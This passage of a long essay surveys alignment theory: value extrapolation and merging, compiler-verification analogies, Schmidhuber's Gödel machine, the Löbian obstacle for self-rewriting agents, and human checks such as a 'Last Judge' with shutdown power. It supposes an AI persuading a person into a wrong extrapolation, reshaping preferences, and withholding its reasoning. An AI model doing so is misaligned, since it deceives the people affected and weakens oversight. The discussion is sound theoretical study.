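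Arbital mentions Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each party has limited influence and can use much of it on the issues it cares about most. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten wouldn't give them more influence. But giving everyone the same influence is itself a choice of weights, and the result also depends on what happens if the parties can't agree.

In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one version, where a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If any other dictator would create heaven for everyone, the random choice has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 for an ordinary person, slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore demand all the world's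 resources in return for doing no harm. Extrapolating their values faithfully doesn't remove the threat, because it comes from what they really want.

Yudkowsky soon stopped treating the coherence rule as a fixed requirement. Two days after writing it, he worried that demanding so much agreement would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. He decided that a strong enough consensus should be able to rewrite the whole procedure, though people might choose to keep the rule.

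### The missing original

Merging works because A and B both started as copies of Base. Fred and Steve didn't start as copies of anyone, and the choice of a common starting point can determine the result. Suppose that after extrapolation, Fred thinks strangers' interests should count fully and Steve thinks they should count half as much as neighbors' interests. Apply the merging rule with three different originals:

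| In the original, strangers count | Fred | Steve | Merged result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Fully | Half | Fully |
| Fully | Fully | Half | Half |
| Not at all | Fully | Half | Interference |

In the first row, only Fred has changed anything, so his view prevails, and in the second, Steve's prevails for the same reason. Neither man's final view changes from row to row, so whoever chooses the original can decide whose view prevails. Possible originals include present custom, the values of a newborn child and the values of a distant ancestor, and these would give different answers.

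Horwitz and colleagues also assume an editor that gives each line a permanent tag, so that their method can match lines across versions. Fred's and Steve's values have no such tags, so if both men care about "fairness", somebody has to decide whether they hold two versions of one value or two values with the same name.

Horwitz and colleagues considered avoiding the original by asking each programmer for a specification and looking for a program that satisfies both. They decided against this because programmers rarely write specifications and no algorithm can find such a program in general. Arbital suggests something similar for people. If two friends ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you should bring one they both like. This works for juice because you can ask them which kinds they like, but neither friend could write down everything a whole future would have to satisfy.

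Testing for interference would be difficult too. In a program, a conflict shows up as different final values for the same variable, and the programmer lists the variables that matter. Whether two people's wishes conflict often depends on what else is possible. Fred's wish for quiet stops conflicting with Steve's wish to play the drums once someone builds a thick enough wall between them. But if Fred wished to kill Steve, and that wish survived extrapolation, no wall would reconcile it with Steve's wish to live.

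## How preservation could be checked

Even if everyone agreed on what an extrapolation must preserve, someone would still have to check whether a particular extrapolation preserved it. Compiler researchers have three ways to check this for programs, and only one requires proving the compiler itself correct.

### Three ways to trust a compiler

Leroy writes S ≈ C for "the compiled program C preserves the meaning of the source S", where ≈ can stand for equality, refinement or one of the weaker notions. A *verified compiler* comes with a proof, done once, that covers everything it will ever compile:

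Comp(S) = C ⟹ S ≈ C

Most of CompCert works this way. In *translation validation*, nobody proves anything about the compiler. After each run, a second program called a validator compares the source with the output. If the validator accepts, the user keeps the output, and otherwise the compiler reports an error. The proof is about the validator:

Validate(S, C) = true ⟹ S ≈ C

An unverified compiler with a verified validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler, because the validator rejects any incorrect output. But a validator, like the method for merging programs, has to be conservative, so it also rejects some correct code.

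Leroy considers this approach attractive as long as the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A program that finds the factors of 8,051 may be complicated, but anyone can check its answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication. Researchers used validators for two optimizations designed for CompCert, one that reorders instructions and one that moves calculations to better places.

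A *certifying compiler* produces each compiled program with a proof that the program meets some specification, such as never reading memory outside its own arrays. Users run a small checker on the proof, so they don't need to trust the compiler or whoever ran it. However, the proof covers only that specification, so a program that prints 11 when it should print 7 can still come with a valid proof of memory safety.

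| Method | What users still have to trust | What the equivalent for values would need |
|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | The definitions of both languages, the proof assistant, and steps outside the proof, such as assembling | A theorem about every possible starting point, and so a semantics for everyone's values |
| Verified validator | The same, but not the compiler | A judge who can compare Fred's values before and after, and who is simpler than the extrapolation |
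| Certifying compiler | The proof checker and the specification | A list of properties that Fred's extrapolated values must have |

The list of properties is the easiest to start on. We could require that the extrapolated Fred still doesn't want anyone to cover the solar system with paperclips, even without a general theory of his values. But the proof would cover only the properties someone thought to list. Yudkowsky raises this problem with proposals to give an AI ten moral principles. He pictures human values as a sum of hundreds of components. If programmers transfer rough versions of the first ten, the AI will disregard the rest, and might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty.

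### Cheap proofs and missing specifications

All three methods need a written specification, whether it defines ≈ or lists properties. The proofs can also be a serious obstacle. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. AI systems can now write machine-checkable proofs, which should greatly reduce the labor.

Proving that the library has no memory errors would be convenient, because programmers know what a memory error is and nobody wants one. The proof wouldn't cover whether the library does what its users need. AI can take over the search for proofs because a small program can check each proof, no matter who or what wrote it. Specifications have no such check, since a proof that code meets the wrong specification is just as valid. An AI could draft a specification of Fred's values, but somebody would then have to compare the draft with what Fred values, and no authoritative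 text sets that out.

### An agent that rewrites itself

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealized agents, includes a case where the specification is given. An AI has a goal written into its code and can rewrite that code, but it must first show that the new version will still serve the goal.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent of this kind. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

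utility of switching now > utility of continuing as before

When it finds both, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite almost anything, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the present program would earn 60 if it never changed, and a proposed replacement would earn 80. The present program also keeps searching for replacements, and if the chance of finding a better one makes waiting worth 85, then it is false that switching now is worth more than waiting, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. Schmidhuber therefore calls every switch the machine makes globally optimal, meaning that it is better than waiting for any alternative the search might find later.

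The machine judges each replacement by the goal it has now. This usually gives it a reason to keep the goal, but not always, because the axioms that define the goal are in code it can rewrite. If a machine that wants diamonds could collect 100 by itself, and someone credibly offers it 1,000 diamonds to start wanting rubies instead, it should accept the offer according to its present goal.

Schmidhuber points out that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove to be one, and that for some tasks it can't prove any. Other proofs may be easy. To show that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief time needed to install the change, the machine doesn't need to calculate the exact utility of making the change or of not making it.

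Proofs become much harder if the replacement will itself make decisions that the present machine can't foresee. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff took up this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property "tiles" if each version of an agent passes it on to the next, like a pattern that repeats across a tiled floor. Their agents act only after proving that an action achieves the goal. Agent 1 is considering whether to build agent 2, which is more capable but follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. Agent 1 would like to reason as follows:

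1. Agent 2 will do something only if it has proved that doing so achieves the goal.
2. Whatever our proof system proves is true.
3. So whatever agent 2 does will achieve the goal.

Agent 1 doesn't need to predict what agent 2 will do, which is important because agent 2 may think of things that agent 1 can't. But agent 1 has no way to prove step 2.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". In 1955, Martin Löb published this theorem:

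If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only if T can already prove P.

Löb's proof uses three facts about □:

- If T proves P, then T also proves □P.
- T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- T proves □P → □□P.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Kurt Gödel's methods let us construct L so that T proves L ↔ (□L → P). Now suppose T proves □P → P.

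1. T proves L → (□L → P), by the construction of L. Applying the first fact and then the second fact twice, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
2. By the third fact, T proves □L → □□L. Combining this with step 1, T proves □L → □P.
3. T proves □P → P by assumption, so T proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the first fact, T also proves □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves P.

For the two agents, let P be "if agent 2 does b, the goal is achieved". Agent 1 knows that agent 2 will do b only if T proves P (□P). To conclude that b would achieve the goal, agent 1 needs □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it can prove this only if it can prove P without relying on agent 2's proof. If T proved □P → P for every P, it would prove every P, including 0 = 1, so its proofs would not show that anything is true.

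Agent 1 couldn't prove that agent 2's decisions would be right even if agent 2 were an exact copy of agent 1, so the obstacle isn't agent 2's goal or competence. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that, for the same reason, several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences. Game theorists and philosophers use these logics to describe rational agents. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

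CompCert avoids the obstacle because its developers prove its properties from the outside, in a proof assistant that they trust. Fred would be in a position more like agent 1's if he had to approve a wiser version of himself on the grounds that it reasons as he does. But people don't reason in a fixed proof system, so Löb's theorem doesn't show that he can't approve it on those grounds.

### Partial remedies

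As one remedy, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider giving each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, which can trust one that uses T₈. But after ten rewrites the agent is left with T₀ and can't trust any further successor this way. Each version can also prove less than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the agent.

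Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), mentions another way out, which is to forbid agent 2 from acting and use it only to find proofs. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Agent 2 would then resemble a certifying compiler. If it gives agent 1 an actual proof of P, agent 1 can check each line and so prove P itself, without needing □P → P. The drawback is that the original checker has to stay in place and approve everything, so agent 2 can't do anything whose proof is too long for agent 1 to check.

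Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this, defining one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. The paper's agents maximize expected utility by choosing what they would have wanted to commit to in advance.

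Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. They assume that the agent's utility depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. Then for any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan leads to the same behavior without the rewrite. The two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has planned everything in advance never relies on its later judgment.

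A more realistic agent makes one choice at a time, but its choices may then be poorly coordinated. In one of their examples, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again after being told that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then the expected value of pressing red is 0.8 × $5 = $4 and that of pressing green is 0.2 × $10 = $2. So it presses red, although it would get more by pressing green both times, and this weakness gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

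Demski and colleagues prove that this second kind of agent won't prefer to rewrite itself under assumptions that rule out such cases. Each rewrite can change only one choice and can't lead to further rewrites. The agent must also value its future choices at least as highly as it would if it knew what they were. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe their theorems as sketches and the limits on rewriting as severe.

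Current AI systems are even further from these conditions, since nobody has written their goals as axioms. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that if a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, any guarantees about the old mechanism have to be checked again. It leaves open whether the goals of systems based on language models persist through many such revisions.

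### Keeping a goal and finding one

If researchers removed every obstacle, an agent could prove that its goal would survive any number of rewrites, whatever that goal was. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the machine's total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is "11". A machine with that axiom would pursue such inputs as faithfully as another machine might pursue human happiness.

In 2004, Yudkowsky listed keeping an "abstract invariant" fixed in a self-modifying AI and designing a safe invariant as separate problems. He thought the first was relatively straightforward in theory, though this was nine years before he and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle. He called the second the hard part. His list of ways to wipe out the human species includes building an AI that preserves an invariant its programmers have misunderstood.

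Extrapolation faces the second problem. The self-rewriting agent starts with an exact statement of its goal and has to avoid losing it, but Fred has no such statement. A tiling theorem could keep an AI faithful to Fred's extrapolated values once somebody had worked them out and written them down, but it couldn't show that the values written down were Fred's.

Demski and colleagues also distinguish an AI's trust in its successors from a person's trust in an AI. They consider the latter perhaps even more important, because it concerns which properties an AI should have in the first place. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile from a research mentoring program, describes a project that studies this question using two "logical inductors", mathematical models of reasoners with limited computing power. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, the other represents progress by AI, and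 the project asks when one should trust the other. This is closer to Fred's situation, because human progress doesn't start with a finished statement of what people value.

### Asking the person beforehand

Without a specification, the obvious judge of an extrapolation of Fred's values is Fred. Yudkowsky counts an extrapolation as short-distance if the person "would readily agree with" it once someone explained it, which suggests explaining the extrapolation to Fred and asking whether he agrees. This test works for the diamond but not for the design of an AI, because only an educated Fred could judge the design, and he would himself be a product of the extrapolation.

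In this test, the AI would predict whether Fred would agree, without asking him, because Yudkowsky doesn't expect it to explain itself to people. He guesses that the AI would hurt humanity by arguing or even showing its reasoning, because people should work out their own philosophies, and he wants an AI that will "shut up and help". If the AI misunderstands Fred, the same misunderstanding may affect both the extrapolation and the prediction, so the test could miss the error, as a validator could if it shared its compiler's bugs.

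Yudkowsky also considers having a real human, a "Last Judge" chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before the AI acts irrevocably. He supports some check of this kind by citing a rule of not trusting anything until you see that it works better than you do. But he also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, since he is sure that even a very good future would contain something that horrifies people today.

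Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that follows the wishes of each infant separately. It might turn infants into "super-infants" who never become human adults, because growing up is their parents' idea and not theirs. The judge would see weeping parents, read wise moral arguments for letting it happen, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky writes that if he answered ten such questions, he wouldn't get them all right. A judge with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would have about a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

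Yudkowsky would let programmers switch the AI off but not steer it. Repeatedly switching it off can amount to steering, though, because the programmers could keep rejecting outcomes until they got one they liked. He suggests allowing about three attempts, and calculates that choosing among three gives the programmers 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3). Sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits. The more often Fred could reject an extrapolation, the more the result would reflect his present opinions, including his mistakes.

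Fred's agreement may depend on who explains the extrapolation to him. A very persuasive AI might get him to agree to a wrong extrapolation by choosing which arguments he hears, perhaps without telling him anything false.

Suppose we think an extrapolation has a 50% chance of being faithful, and Fred would accept 95% of faithful ones. If he would accept only 10% of unfaithful ones, his agreement raises that chance to about 90%. If a very persuasive AI could get him to accept 90% of unfaithful ones, his agreement raises it only to about 51%.

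### Asking the person afterwards

The later Fred would at least understand what he was judging. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose using a person's later preferences in this way, though they write about people whose preferences change as they use AI systems, not about extrapolation. One of their conditions, "reflective endorsement", sets a limit on the person's dissatisfaction with everything that has happened, judged by their preferences at the end of some period. They choose the end because people often come to regret what they wanted in the moment, or to be glad of something that was unpleasant at the time.

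An AI could meet this condition by giving Fred a passion for coal and then filling his house with it, so Kanwal and Tran add other conditions. The AI may not shift a person's preferences too far or too fast relative to a baseline, such as how they would have developed with minimal intervention. It also may not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences.

The limit on influence would exclude a sudden passion for coal, but it depends on the size of a change, not on whether the change is an improvement. Fred might change more by losing his hatred of Steve than by acquiring a mild interest in coal. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence.

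Their formula can also miss influence, because it compares average preferences. Suppose we rate Fred's concern for strangers from 0 to 10, and it would stay at 5 without the AI. If the AI is equally likely to push it to 0 or to 10, the average is still 5, so the formula counts this as no influence. Applying the limit to each possible outcome separately would fix this. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, which baseline to use and where to set the limits.

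Kanwal and Tran explain that earlier work by Micah Carroll and colleagues shows that existing ways of training AI favor people's preferences at particular moments. Systems that learn from demonstrations favor the preferences people had at the start, while systems that learn from people's ratings favor the ones they have after interacting with the AI. Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious criterion that doesn't favor any moment. It requires the AI's behavior to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always meets this criterion, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the criterion would often recommend it.

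Requiring approval from both the earlier and the later Fred is less strict. It excludes the passion for coal, which the earlier Fred would refuse. It also excludes the AI design that he would favor after years of education, because he can't yet judge it. He could agree to the education without knowing where it would lead, as people do when they go to university. This would show that he accepts the process, but he might still have refused the result had he understood it. That could happen even if he agreed to every step, as in his slide toward killing people over minor offenses.
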